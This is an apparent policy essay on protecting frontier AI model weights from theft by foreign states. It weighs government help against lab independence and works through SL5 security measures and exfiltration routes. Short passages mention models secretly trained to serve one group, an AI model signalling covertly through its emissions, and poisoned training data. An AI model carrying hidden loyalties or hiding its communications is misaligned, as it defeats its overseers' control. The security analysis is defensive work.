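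Suppose an illegal operation needs 20 officials, each with an independent 10% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all 20 go along is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If AI does most of the work and the operation needs only two officials, the chance is 0.9², or 81%. The 12% figure is probably too low, because people copy their colleagues and leaders choose subordinates who are likely to obey, but needing fewer officials would still make it more likely that all of them go along.

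Aschenbrenner uses this point against private companies. In *Situational Awareness*, he writes that the chief executive of a lab with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, could plausibly overthrow the government. The executive wouldn't need the lab's employees, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. But an official who commanded the same system could also act without the civil service.

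His answer is to build the refusal into the AIs. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that developers should program them to follow the constitution, just as generals must not follow unlawful orders. This could work very well, since a model that refused illegal orders would refuse them in every office that used it. But it would also make the people who train the model, and those who direct them, extremely powerful. Forethought worries about "secret loyalties", where someone trains a model to serve a particular person or group while it appears to serve everyone. A single project would have fewer outside experts who could detect this. Direction of development may therefore be the most dangerous of the three kinds of control for officials to hold alone, because it includes the power to decide what the model will refuse to do.

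Some supporters of a national project share the concern. Harris and Harris write that superintelligence would concentrate power in unprecedented ways and that traditional checks and balances weren't designed for it. They want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or small group could use the technology unchecked. That is a strange model, because an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent.

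This argument depends on AI that can reliably replace soldiers, analysts and lawyers. Officials with custody of a weaker model would gain a useful tool but would still need most of the people they need now.

### Officials or executives

Aschenbrenner's best reply is that somebody has to control these systems, and that private executives are a worse choice than the government because voters can't remove them. In *Situational Awareness* he calls his argument "Burkean", after Edmund Burke, who valued institutions that had lasted. American courts, laws and military norms have restrained the government for more than two centuries. The AI labs' governance structures, he writes, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He seems to mean the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023.

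He also points out that the country restrains its military through one chain of command and institutions that can hold commanders to account, not by giving private companies nuclear weapons of their own. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of strategies and open research questions, says that centralising AI development may be crucial if governments are to keep control of society and their monopoly on violence. On this view, leaving the technology with the companies also transfers power, but to people with no public mandate.

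Dwarkesh Patel, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, replied that whatever lets a company executive stage a coup would let a president do the same. In mid-2024, he already thought that president was likely to be Donald Trump. He said that American institutions had nearly broken several times, that their survival so far doesn't prove the risk was low, and that most countries have done worse. He also called nationalisation irreversible, and wanted to wait for better evidence about how fast AI would advance before anyone attempted it.

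Aschenbrenner replied that he didn't expect nationalisation until the danger was plain, and that companies would return to civilian work afterwards, as Boeing did. Patel doubted the comparison. After the Second World War the government still needed things that private industry and ordinary people could provide, but a project with its own robot factories and decades of extra science might need nothing from outsiders. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a similar situation, in which the first project to build AGI might hand power back to others, but only if it chose to.

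A commenter on the LessWrong post *On Dwarksh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner* pointed out another weakness in the comparison with nuclear weapons. A leader can use nuclear weapons to destroy a country but not to run it as he pleases. A superintelligence that followed his orders could help him run it that way, so the temptation to misuse the AI would be much greater. Governments' restraint with nuclear weapons is therefore only modest evidence of how they would behave with AI.

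Critics answer the Burkean argument most directly by pointing to secrecy. Elections, courts and congressional oversight all need information that strong security restricts. Voters can't punish a president for misusing a model they have never heard of. Aschenbrenner recognises part of the problem, so he wants Congress involved and the Senate to confirm the project's leaders, but he admits that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would function. The record he relies on comes mostly from institutions that operated in public, and those institutions were largely absent from the Manhattan Project, his main comparison.

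Companies also keep secrets, and Congress doesn't confirm their executives. The critics give good reasons to doubt that constitutional checks would work as well on a secret AI project as they have elsewhere, but they don't show that control by executives would be safer. Patel didn't claim this either. He said that if one company had a year's lead, he would worry about private control as well as about Trump. At the time, he preferred to have several companies competing, with the government involved in their security and each company talking to the president's national security adviser before starting its next big training run. That would give officials something like a veto while leaving the models in private hands.

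### Racing and escalation

Other critics of Aschenbrenner worry mainly about conflict between countries. Their objection would stand even if every official in the project were honest and every check worked.

The argument draws on securitisation theory, which holds that an issue becomes a security matter when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the relevant audience agrees. Measures that people would normally reject then become acceptable. Terrorism, for example, has justified surveillance that people would not tolerate for the sake of road safety, although cars kill far more people. If this is right, Aschenbrenner understates his influence when he says he is mostly making a forecast, because persuading officials that AGI is a contest for national survival makes the government project and the race more likely.

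In a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, Nathan Sears examined ten dangers presented as threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, global warming and the hole in the ozone layer. He found that the great powers tended to fail when they treated a danger as a matter of national security, because each tried to gain an advantage over the others. They did better when they treated it as a common threat, as with the ozone layer. Critics infer that an American project to beat China would make it harder to agree on limits or a pause.

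The cases don't establish whether talk of national survival makes countries less likely to cooperate. Countries that already distrust each other are more likely to talk this way and also less likely to cooperate, so the talk may do less harm than it seems to. Countries also gave up far less by replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer than they would by giving up a technology that might decide wars.

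Forethought is less certain about the race. Pooling American computing power could increase the country's lead and give it time to slow down when the systems became dangerous, as Aschenbrenner hopes. But China might respond by merging its own efforts or by trying to slow the American project, for instance by blockading Taiwan, which makes many of the world's advanced chips. A government that had justified its project by the need to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause, even with a comfortable lead. If either country believed that the other's AI would soon defeat its nuclear deterrent, it would have a reason to attack first.

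These are reasons to be wary of a national project with a mission to win, but they apply much less to ordinary security help. A rival government is unlikely to feel threatened because the NSA has told Anthropic about a flaw in its software, and better protection might ease a race if it made each side less afraid of theft.

### What would show that assistance transfers control

Custody and a merged project would clearly give officials control. For warnings, advice and testing, the claim needs evidence about what happens to labs that accept them. The simplest test would compare a lab's freedom before and after it accepts such help. If officials began to get early access to models, or to delay releases, only after the lab came to rely on their help, that would support the critics. The evidence would be stronger if labs without such help kept their freedom over the same period.

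Researchers would have to rule out the possibility that officials wanted control for some other reason and would have obtained it anyway. If a government can impose the same demands by statute or emergency order on a lab it has never helped, its power doesn't come from the partnership. A rise in official influence across the whole industry would therefore be little evidence that protection transfers control.

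Refusals would be more informative. If a lab turned down an unrelated request, such as a new military use of its model, and an agency then stopped sending it warnings or withdrew its employees' clearances, that would be strong evidence that assistance had become leverage. Internal messages showing that executives accepted a demand because they feared such a response would be nearly as strong, though companies rarely publish them and some might be classified. A lab that refused and kept receiving the same warnings, tests and clearances would be evidence against the argument, especially if the request had mattered a great deal to the White House.

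## Positions between the two

Several people who work on lab security think the labs need more protection than they have, but don't want officials to end up in charge of the models. They disagree about how much help companies need from the state, and about whether refusing it would keep the government out.

### State expertise without state custody

Jeffrey Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022 and then ran Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies how people could misuse AI. In his February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he said commercial incentives might take companies to SL3, and perhaps a few to SL4. He thought companies wouldn't reach SL5, which he guessed would cost about a third of an AI company's budget.

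Ladish's best argument for government help is that a lab can't really know it has reached SL5 until somebody as capable as a top intelligence service has tried to break in. He thought that state hackers were much better than the best commercial testers and could do things that would be illegal for a private firm, such as sending spies to work at the lab. He also wanted armed guards at data centres, and thought the government could screen staff in ways that hiring laws don't allow companies to.

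Ladish was confident that labs need the state's expertise, but he didn't want to hand the whole problem to the government. He noted that hackers had got into the NSA and the FBI, and he thought that most of the best defenders worked for technology companies, which pay more and understand AI systems better. He was also "quite worried" about a government having exclusive control of such a powerful technology. He settled on a partnership, but admitted that he had no clear plan for one and that it might involve partial nationalisation, with the government securing the computing facilities.

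Sella Nevo's 2025 proposal supplies much of the missing plan. The White House National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy would lead a "sprint" of two to three years to give the country the option of SL5, so that labs or agencies could adopt it quickly if models became important enough. Developing the SL5 tools would not in itself slow a lab's research, which would slow only when somebody decided to use them.

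Nevo wants the agencies to help secure the hardware, in addition to providing warnings, code audits and staged attacks. The US government has techniques for making equipment hard to tamper with, some of which it has been reluctant to share. Under Nevo's proposal, agencies would license or release these techniques to industry. The National Science Foundation and DARPA would fund more secure chips and clusters, and the Commerce Department would trace components from the factory to the data centre to find places where a foreign state could interfere with them.

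Companies would keep much of their control under most of this plan, because an agency can release an anti-tamper technique or warn a lab about a supplier without holding the lab's weights or directing its research. In the last step, however, the government would own the SL5 data centres. Nevo considers each measure worthwhile by itself, so Washington could stop before that step. But he doubts that any existing site is secure enough, so a lab that wanted protection from the strongest states would probably have to move its models into a federal building, giving the government the custody that this position was meant to avoid.

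Nevo also doesn't settle whether companies would have to adopt the tools. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), compared four ways to improve the labs' security, drawing on interviews and on existing security rules in industries such as nuclear power and health care.

| Approach | Who has to comply | Security achieved |
|---|---|---|
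| Mandatory government standards | All developers of high-risk models | High |
| Approval for federal use | Companies that want government business | Medium |
| Industry certification | Companies that choose to join | Medium-low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low |

The last row includes intelligence sharing, government break-in tests and access to official vetting, much of what Nevo and Ladish want. Mitch and colleagues rate it low because it would protect only participating companies, and only in particular areas. They expect that only mandatory standards would defend against foreign states.

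These ratings are the researchers' judgments. They interviewed 17 people, few of them current lab employees, and found too little public data to say which existing rules produce the best security. Their reasoning is still persuasive, because even excellent help can't protect a lab that declines it. Using state expertise to protect every frontier lab therefore probably requires some compulsion. Under the mandatory scheme that Mitch and colleagues describe, officials could suspend a company's operations, which would give the government something close to a veto, though the company would keep its model weights.

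The US government has begun with a much milder measure. In August 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft analysis of the threats to AI data centres, with basic recommendations. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, companies are free to ignore the draft, and its stated purpose is to prepare for more specific guidelines. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, called on NIST to write a security standard for these data centres together with the NSA, the Pentagon and industry.

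### Standards, customers and suppliers

Others think the labs can do most of the security work themselves, because they have money, skilled engineers and a commercial reason to protect what they make. Several labs have also voluntarily published security commitments.

Lisa Thiergart is probably the best defender of this view, but even she doesn't think companies can do everything alone. In her 2025 talk, she said that SL5, "unlike security level four and below", would require industry and government to work together. This implies that, without government help, companies could protect themselves from the ordinary operations of leading intelligence services, but not from their top-priority ones.

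Thiergart prefers private measures mainly because government methods suit the labs badly. Under government secrecy programmes, people learn only what they need for their own task, which she thinks would make AI research prohibitively slow. Few leading engineers would agree to live beside a data centre in the desert. She proposes adapting government methods where possible and inventing new ones elsewhere.

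Thiergart leads the SL5 Task Force, which brings together labs, data centre operators, chip suppliers and government specialists. It aims to let American labs put SL5 in place within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. Contributors to its draft standard include OpenAI's security chief and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA, though Thiergart and colleagues caution that contributors don't necessarily endorse all of it. They also write in the draft that government involvement may ultimately be necessary in places.

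Specialist suppliers could reduce the cost, because a firm that solves a problem for one lab can sell the solution to the others. Joint prototypes could also help by showing which measures labs can work with before anyone builds a full-sized site. Thiergart founded and runs a technology lab that is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs, according to her profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

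Existing shared standards are not good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* found that, except at classified sites, they rarely require enough protection against emanations, the electronic signals that leak from equipment and can reveal what it is doing. Monitoring tools that work in ordinary offices may also fail to keep up with the amount of data moving through an AI data centre. Industry could write better standards without new government powers, but getting every lab to follow them would be harder.

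Customers might supply some of the pressure for better security. Trout, Dattani and Kvist argue in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that large customers will want AI vendors to carry insurance, and that insurers will demand safeguards before selling it. They compare this to electricity, where insurers funded a laboratory that tested products for fire risk. All three work for or advise a company that develops standards and audits for AI insurance, so they have a stake in the idea. They admit that nobody can yet model the risks of frontier systems well enough.

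Trout and colleagues don't claim that insurance would stop foreign intelligence services, and there is good reason to doubt it would. A bank that uses an AI model cares whether the vendor leaks the bank's data or the model gives the bank's customers false advice, but it loses very little if China gets a copy of the weights. The lab's customers therefore have much more reason to demand protection for their own information than for the weights.

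Industry certification has a similar weakness. Mitch and colleagues expect a voluntary scheme to set fairly lenient requirements so that companies will join, although they think developers may comply more sincerely with rules they helped write. The payment card industry has its own security standard, but shops that want to take cards have little choice about following it. AI labs would face comparable pressure only if their major customers or insurers required certification.

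Anthropic's experience suggests how far a company will go alone. In a post on the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, Anthropic (2026) reports that it put its "ASL-3" safeguards in place without outside help and at reasonable cost. Those safeguards are meant to stop most attackers from stealing its weights, but not state programmes that target the company. Anthropic warns that the strong measures its earlier policy set out for more capable models might be impossible without collective action, and cites RAND's judgment about SL5.

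The revised policy also doesn't commit Anthropic to SL4, which is now only a recommendation for the whole industry, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic says it made such changes because it could fall behind less careful competitors if it adopted costly measures alone. It would do more if other companies did too, or if it had a clear lead. The obstacle to SL4 therefore looks more like competition than a lack of state expertise. If so, a binding rule for every lab would help more than assistance from the NSA.

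### Control whatever the labs do

Labs might have less to lose by accepting help if the government is going to take control anyway. *Soft Nationalization* (Cheng and Katzke, 2024), published two months after Aschenbrenner's essay, gives the best-developed forecast of government control. It argues that Aschenbrenner is wrong to expect a single government project, because AI labs are closely tied to some of the world's largest companies and a takeover would meet enormous legal and political resistance. Policymakers would also worry that a takeover would slow the private research that gives the United States its lead.

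Cheng and Katzke expect the government to gain control gradually instead, by pulling one policy lever after another as its security worries grow. They describe 13 groups of levers, each running from mild measures to severe ones. These examples come from across their list:

| Area | Milder levers | Stronger levers |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Inspections and permanent government liaisons | Seats on the board, approval of executives |
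| Research and sales | Reports on large training runs and major customers | Licences for development, a government agency as sole distributor |
| Security | Required cybersecurity practices and audits | Classified research, mandatory clearances, an official power to switch models off |
| Ownership | A minority shareholding | A full buyout |

One of their hypothetical scenarios shows how the levers could be used together. In 2029, American intelligence learns that China has made a breakthrough in autonomous weapons. The government responds by requiring labs to devote substantial resources to military AI and key researchers to get security clearances. It also puts its representatives on company boards, restricts what researchers may share abroad and introduces permits for advanced chips. Officials would then direct much of the labs' development without buying any of the companies.

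Cheng and Katzke list clearances and security audits alongside board seats and buyouts as levers of government control. If they are right, a lab that refuses security help closes only one of many routes to that control. But they don't advise labs to accept the help, and they say explicitly that they aren't recommending any of the levers. The conclusion that refusal achieves little is inferred from their forecast and depends on how much control the government could get without a security partnership.

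Suppose, for illustration, that government help would reduce the chance of a foreign state stealing a lab's model from 40% to 15%, and that the chance of officials taking control in a crisis would be 80% if the lab had accepted help and 75% if it had refused. Refusing would then lower the risk of government control by 5 percentage points and raise the risk of theft by 25, which seems unwise unless government control would be far worse than theft. But if refusing cut the chance of government control to 20%, a reduction of 60 points, a lab might reasonably turn the help down.

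The forecast is also easier to confirm than it first appears, because a moderate increase in ordinary regulation could count as soft nationalisation. The mildest levers include one-off contracts and incident-reporting rules, which are common in industries not considered nationalised. The bolder claim is that a combination of levers can satisfy the government's security concerns in nearly every scenario, leaving full ownership as a last resort.

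By May 2026 all the major American labs had agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). In August the White House introduced a classified cybersecurity review that is legally voluntary. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) pointed out that companies might have little choice in practice, because the government also controls contracts, research funding and export permissions.

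However, Anthropic made one of the year's most important release decisions by itself. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from wide release because the model could find and exploit serious software flaws. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued that no regulator could have required this restraint and no government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model. This is evidence against the idea that the government already controls the labs, but weaker evidence against Cheng and Katzke, who expect officials to gain new powers after a scare.

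### What the disagreement turns on

Much depends on what only a state can supply at SL5. If it is classified warnings and realistic simulated attacks, Nevo's programme could give labs what they need while they keep their models. If private firms can learn to simulate attacks equally well and vet staff well enough, Thiergart's industry-led approach might go further than she expects. Aschenbrenner's argument requires that what the state supplies work only on a site the government runs. If the most pessimistic of RAND's experts are right that nothing seriously hinders a top-priority operation, even a government project would be a poor defence.

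The critics' case depends more on what companies have had to give up in return for government help. Labs have now worked with American agencies long enough for there to be some record of this. If the agencies made few demands in return, Ladish's kind of partnership would look safer than the critics suggest.

Whether staying independent protects a lab from government control also depends on which of Cheng and Katzke's levers a president can use today and which would need a new law. If existing emergency powers and export controls already reach a lab's weights and customers, refusing to work with the NSA won't protect the lab. But if the strongest levers require Congress to act, an independent lab gains time and a public debate before it loses control.

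A lab can use a government's security expertise without ceding control only if effective barriers separate the officials who protect its model from those who want to use it. Nevo's plan would test those barriers early, because a single pilot site could hold a company's most sensitive model and also serve the agencies with the most reason to want it.

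## Which parts of top-tier security only a state can supply

Two documents describe in detail what SL5 would require. RAND's 2024 benchmark lists measures for a company's whole operation, with each level adding to the ones below it. The 2026 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and chips, and leaves the rest to later versions. Both are based on expert judgement about what would stop a top-priority state operation, not on tests of a finished facility.

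### Keeping the weights in

The draft standard starts with a network that has no connection to the outside world. This network contains "weight enclaves", which hold only the machines that need direct access to the weights. Each enclave sits in a single building. The company has to test and digitally sign every program before it runs in an enclave, so researchers can't type code straight into one. Encrypted lines may link separate sites, but each line needs two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic.

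Hardware also limits how much data can leave an enclave, so even an undetected thief couldn't get the weights out in a useful time. For a fully isolated network, RAND suggests a limit of 50 gigabytes a month across all forms of communication. A thief who used the entire allowance would need 20 months to extract a one-terabyte model.

However, the thief may not need the whole file. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, and a copy that keeps only four bits per weight can still perform fairly well. That copy would be a quarter of the size, so a thief could extract it in five months. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the full file. Some of its experts thought these limits extremely useful and cheap, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work. The limits do little to protect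 algorithmic secrets.

A company can build nearly all of this without anyone's permission. The main exception is encryption devices that the NSA certifies as "Type 1", which only government agencies and contractors can get. Thiergart and colleagues say these devices may be preferable to the best commercial ones, but leave open whether SL5 needs them.

Customers can't reach an isolated model over the internet. The draft accepts this limit because it is written mainly for a lab close to automating AI research, which may gain more from using a model internally than from selling access to it. Sella Nevo said in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and know that attackers couldn't extract its weights. Researchers had already recovered parts of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries.

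RAND proposes a sealed device that would hold the weights and do nothing except answer queries and carry out limited further training. RAND knew of no such device. A government data centre would have the same problem, because the device would still have to be invented, whatever legal powers the operator had.

### Protecting the weights while a chip uses them

Encryption protects model weights in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt the weights to use them. Confidential computing decrypts and uses them inside a protected part of the processor that the rest of the machine can't read. According to an Anthropic paper on the technique, this protected area disables the tools programmers normally use to watch or alter a running program, and it produces a signed proof of which code is running. The paper covers only the period when a model is answering queries, so an insecure backup elsewhere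 would still be easy to steal.

Experts overwhelmingly agreed with RAND that confidential computing would be a major improvement. In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues require chips that isolate their own memory, encrypt the traffic between them and detect tampering. The chips on sale in early 2026 still fell short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate central processor to isolate their memory, and commercial security designs generally don't try to stop an attacker who can physically handle the chip. Even on chips that met the requirements, an attacker might combine several permitted operations to smuggle data out.

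Chip makers have to design these features into a chip before they manufacture it, so a lab that wants them must start negotiating years in advance. The government may not have more influence over Nvidia than Nvidia's largest customers do. It is unclear whether chip makers could match the government's own anti-tamper methods, which Nevo wants the government to share.

Computers also leak information through radio signals and changes in their power use. The draft requires shielded rooms and filtered power supplies. It also requires machines that process the weights to be kept in shielded cabinets that cut the power of escaping signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. The cabinets would also guard against an AI model that tried to communicate secretly by varying its own emissions.

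Companies can buy shielding. RAND advises companies seeking the top level of building security to consult government bodies for the full specifications of top-secret facilities, but says that "accreditation by the government is not necessary".

### Suppliers and staff

A foreign state that alters a chip in the factory can get around every other defence. The draft tells companies to keep an inventory of suppliers, buy from more than one where possible, test a sample of chips before accepting them, and inspect important parts with X-rays and electrical tests. Companies can do this themselves, but inspections may miss a carefully hidden change, and companies have no spies to report that a supplier is compromised. RAND suggests that the national security community could provide a short list of trusted hardware suppliers. Providing the list would require little from the government and would not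 reveal anything to officials about a lab's models.

The Defense Department also runs Trusted Foundry, a programme of vetted chip makers that private companies can use only for government contracts. Thiergart and colleagues say it could be useful for some components.

The law limits how a company vets its staff more than how it chooses suppliers. Under the draft, every employee fills in a private version of the SF-86, the long form Americans complete to get a security clearance. Employees in the two most sensitive tiers also have interviews, as do their references. The company repeats the checks every 18 months for the lowest tier and every 13 months for the highest.

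But a private employer can't lawfully consult intelligence files. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may restrict how closely it can monitor employees, and federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. Thiergart and colleagues call their scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but labs may have to supplement it through classified contracts, shared information or a new law.

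A government could allow AI labs to vet their staff more thoroughly without placing officials inside the labs. Nevo cites the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear power plants, as a precedent for exempting sensitive jobs from ordinary employment law. The plants screen their workers under federal rules, but private companies own and run many of the plants.

Government vetting could also keep a lab from employing many of the people it most wants. According to AI Frontiers, a standard background check can take months or years and might be impossible to complete for many researchers, since by some measures nearly half of the top ones are originally from China. Clearances also don't eliminate the insider threat. Edward Snowden had one when he leaked NSA files in 2013, and the agency responded by requiring two people to approve sensitive tasks. Any company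 can adopt the same rule, which the draft SL5 standard includes.

### Armed guards and expert attackers

RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for several armed guards at all times. The draft standard doesn't mention armed guards, though it requires someone to respond to an alarm within five or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its sensitive material. The omission may not be a disagreement with RAND, because the draft leaves out many measures that a company could add quickly.

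Companies can hire armed guards where the law permits, as American nuclear plants already do. No private force could be expected to defeat a foreign commando unit, but guards might only need to delay the attackers until the police arrived or the machines destroyed their encryption keys. Tamper-resistant chips can erase their keys when someone attacks them, and RAND recommends that companies keep no other way to recover those keys. Neither the company nor the attackers could then read that copy of the model. Erasing keys doesn't protect researchers from kidnapping or threats, for which RAND recommends bodyguards and help from counterintelligence officers.

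RAND's requirements suggest that a company can buy a good deal of expert testing, the measure that supporters of government help most often say it can't buy. At SL4, a company should have about 100 security staff, including at least ten with direct experience of capable state hackers, and outside testers with a record of dealing with foreign intelligence services. At SL5, it should add a team of leading experts who look for unknown software flaws. RAND cites Google's Project Zero, which is entirely private, as a model for this team.

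Former spies and private experts still can't use an agency's current stock of undisclosed software flaws, and they may not know its newest methods. That is the argument for Nevo's staged attacks, but an agency has a reason not to use its best tools in them. RAND notes that attackers risk exposing a valuable flaw each time they use it, and a lab that detected one during a test would want to fix it. The government would have to decide that protecting the lab was worth losing a way into foreign computers.

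### Who can supply what

The measures sort roughly as follows. "Permission" includes access to government programmes closed to ordinary companies. "Disputed" marks entries where experts disagree or where it is unclear whether SL5 needs the government's contribution.

| Measure | A company can buy or build | Needs legal permission | Needs classified knowledge | Needs state force or penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
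| Isolated network | Separate network, signed code, commercial encryptors | NSA Type 1 encryptors (disputed) | None | None |
| Weights encrypted in use | Secure chips, once suppliers make them | None | Government anti-tamper methods (disputed) | None |
| Limits on outgoing data | Hardware caps and monitoring (value disputed) | None | None | None |
| Shielding against emissions | Shielded rooms and cabinets | None | Full government specifications (disputed) | None |
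| Supply-chain checks | Inspections, tests, several suppliers | Trusted Foundry (disputed) | Intelligence about compromised suppliers | Prosecution of saboteurs |
| Staff vetting | Disclosure forms, interviews, two-person rules | Deeper checks and monitoring | Intelligence files on foreign agents (disputed) | Prosecution of spies |
| Armed response | Private guards, machines that erase keys | Firearms licences | Warnings of planned attacks | Police or soldiers against a foreign force |
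| Expert attackers | In-house teams and commercial testers | Some tests that would otherwise be illegal | Agencies' current flaws and methods (disputed) | None |

Most entries in the first column are expensive but ordinary. A lab would see little in the last column as a partnership, because police and prosecutors also protect companies that have no special relationship with the government. The main disagreement is over the disputed entries, especially staff vetting and expert testing.

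Some SL5 protections appear in none of these columns because nobody can supply them yet. A lab has to bring training data into its isolated network, and a foreign state could hide attacks in that data. Thiergart and colleagues require companies to hold incoming data in a separate area and screen it, but they write that even the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Government assistance might fund research into detecting these attacks, but it wouldn't give labs a working detector.

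### Why rules for secret facilities don't fit

The draft borrows much of its building design from ICD 705, a 2010 directive that governs the rooms where American intelligence agencies handle highly classified information. These rooms have solid walls, soundproofing, alarms and no phones. A frontier data centre also houses enormous numbers of chips and the power and cooling equipment to run them. Thiergart and colleagues write that SL5 may generally need an updated version of the directive, with extra rules for AI data centres.

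The existing rules don't settle how far separate secure areas can safely share power, cooling and fire suppression, or whether weights need their own cabinet, room or building. It is also unclear whether a model can train across several sites if large transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. A government project would face the same questions from the start.

Civilian standards also have gaps. The Foundation for American Innovation found that the standards still need to define model weights and partly trained copies of models as critical data. It also found that the networks connecting AI chips have no points where a defender can inspect traffic. Labs either treat their sites as ordinary data centres or invent their own controls, and they have no proven way to show that these controls work.

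Following ICD 705, the rules for secret facilities, doesn't guarantee good security either. According to an article from AFCEA, an association for people who work in military communications and intelligence, officials often apply the rules as a checklist instead of weighing the actual risks at a site. This adds cost and delay for contractors and can keep smaller firms out of sensitive programmes. A lab that invited the government to accredit its buildings could face the same delay without getting much extra protection.

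It's also unclear which part of the government would do the work, including sharing any knowledge that labs need. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that data centres don't count as critical infrastructure under the federal framework that gives agencies responsibility for vital industries, so no agency is responsible for analysing new risks to them and coordinating with their owners.

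### Why small contributions can matter

State help could be very valuable even if it improves each defence only slightly. RAND warns that different kinds of attack can be independent paths to the weights, so excellent software security doesn't protect them from a bribed engineer.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a foreign service has 20 independent routes to a lab's weights and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. If classified warnings, better vetting and tougher tests reduced each route's chance to 0.3%, the chance of theft would fall to 1 − 0.997²⁰, or about 6%. A reduction of 0.7 percentage points per route would therefore cut the chance of theft by about two thirds.

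Independence here means that success or failure on one route doesn't change the odds on the others. Real routes are often connected, because the same careless administrator or flawed program can expose several at once. The total chance of theft would be 1% if all 20 routes always succeeded or failed together, and 20% if no two could ever succeed together. The 18% figure is therefore close to the worst case for routes with these odds. But a partial success on one route can make another easier, as when a stolen password helps someone plant a device, and then 1% per route would be too low.

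The routes are unlikely to be equally dangerous. Suppose bribery succeeds 10% of the time and each of the other 19 routes succeeds 1% of the time. The total chance of theft is then about 26%. If better vetting cuts the bribery figure to 2%, the total falls to 19%. A fivefold cut to one of the other routes would lower the total by less than one percentage point. So a government that could help with only one thing should strengthen the lab's weakest point, which may well be its staff.

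RAND's own estimates partly support that guess. Its experts judged that a top-priority state operation would have more than an 80% chance of success with each of five methods that rely on people, including bribery, extortion and placing a spy through the hiring process. The estimates assume an ordinary technology company with basic security, and they count an attack as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if it doesn't steal them. But they suggest that a lab with good software and weak vetting would still be vulnerable.

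Layers of defence have the opposite effect, because a thief on any one route may have to break through all of them. RAND asks for eight independent layers at SL5, up from four at SL4. If each layer failed half the time, four would let an attacker through 6% of the time and eight only 0.4%. That benefit disappears if one administrator can switch off all eight. A company can build the layers itself, but it may need someone to attack them with unfamiliar methods to discover that two share a weakness.

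Government help can open new routes for attackers as well as close existing ones. Every official who visits the site, holds a password or keeps a report on its weaknesses is another person whom a foreign intelligence service could bribe or hack. In the first example, one new route with a 1% chance of success would raise the attacker's total chance of success after government help from about 6% to 7%. The help would still be well worth having, but it would be worth much less if the agency were badly protected.

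### Cost, time and lost research

Nevo doesn't break down the estimate of tens of billions of dollars for full-scale SL5 data centres, so it's hard to tell how much of that a lab would spend anyway on an ordinary data centre of the same size. The smaller pilot sites could run finished models but not train them from scratch, so they would protect a model only after the company had trained it somewhere less secure.

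The time estimates agree more closely. Nevo's sprint would take two to three years, and the SL5 Task Force gives 2028 or 2029. The Task Force hopes labs could then switch on SL5 within months, which is realistic only if the buildings and chips are already in place. In May 2025, Thiergart thought the infrastructure should be ready within one to two years and that the effort was probably about three years late. The 2028 target is later than that timeline allows.

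None of RAND, Nevo or the Task Force estimates how much research speed labs would lose, but they describe where the losses would come from. Strict code review inside weight enclaves would slow experiments that need direct access to the weights. RAND says popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings give users full access to the weights, so labs would have to replace or restrict these tools. Popular machine-learning software would probably fail a strict security review because it depends on so much outside code.

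The size of the loss depends heavily on how many people must work under these rules. Nevo told AI Frontiers that most of a lab's work doesn't require reading the weights of its best model, so SL5 would affect only small groups. RAND's SL3 benchmark already allows only 100 people limited access to run their own code on the weights, 50 direct access on an isolated network, and 20 the ability to make copies.

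The draft standard seems to affect many more people, because it also protects research and software that could help a rival build a similar model. Any system with a network path to protected information has to sit inside a secure area, even if the system is in a remote office in San Francisco. Nobody may bring a wireless device into that area, and anyone without the highest private clearance needs a constant escort there. If most researchers used these systems every day, the lab would have to give hundreds of people its highest clearance or hire many escorts.

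Thiergart and colleagues try to limit the damage by letting AI models run experiments in confined parts of the wider network, outside the weight enclaves. They say the exact building requirements depend on whether a lab wants to protect only its weights or its algorithmic secrets too. Nevo's small groups are plausible for protecting weights but much less so for protecting secrets, because many more people work with the secrets. A lab could therefore reach something like SL5 for its weights without losing much research time and still leak the methods behind them.

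Labs' public statements suggest that they are still well short of SL5. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards don't cover state programmes that target the company, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic as expecting to need such protection later, especially if AI progress sped up dramatically.

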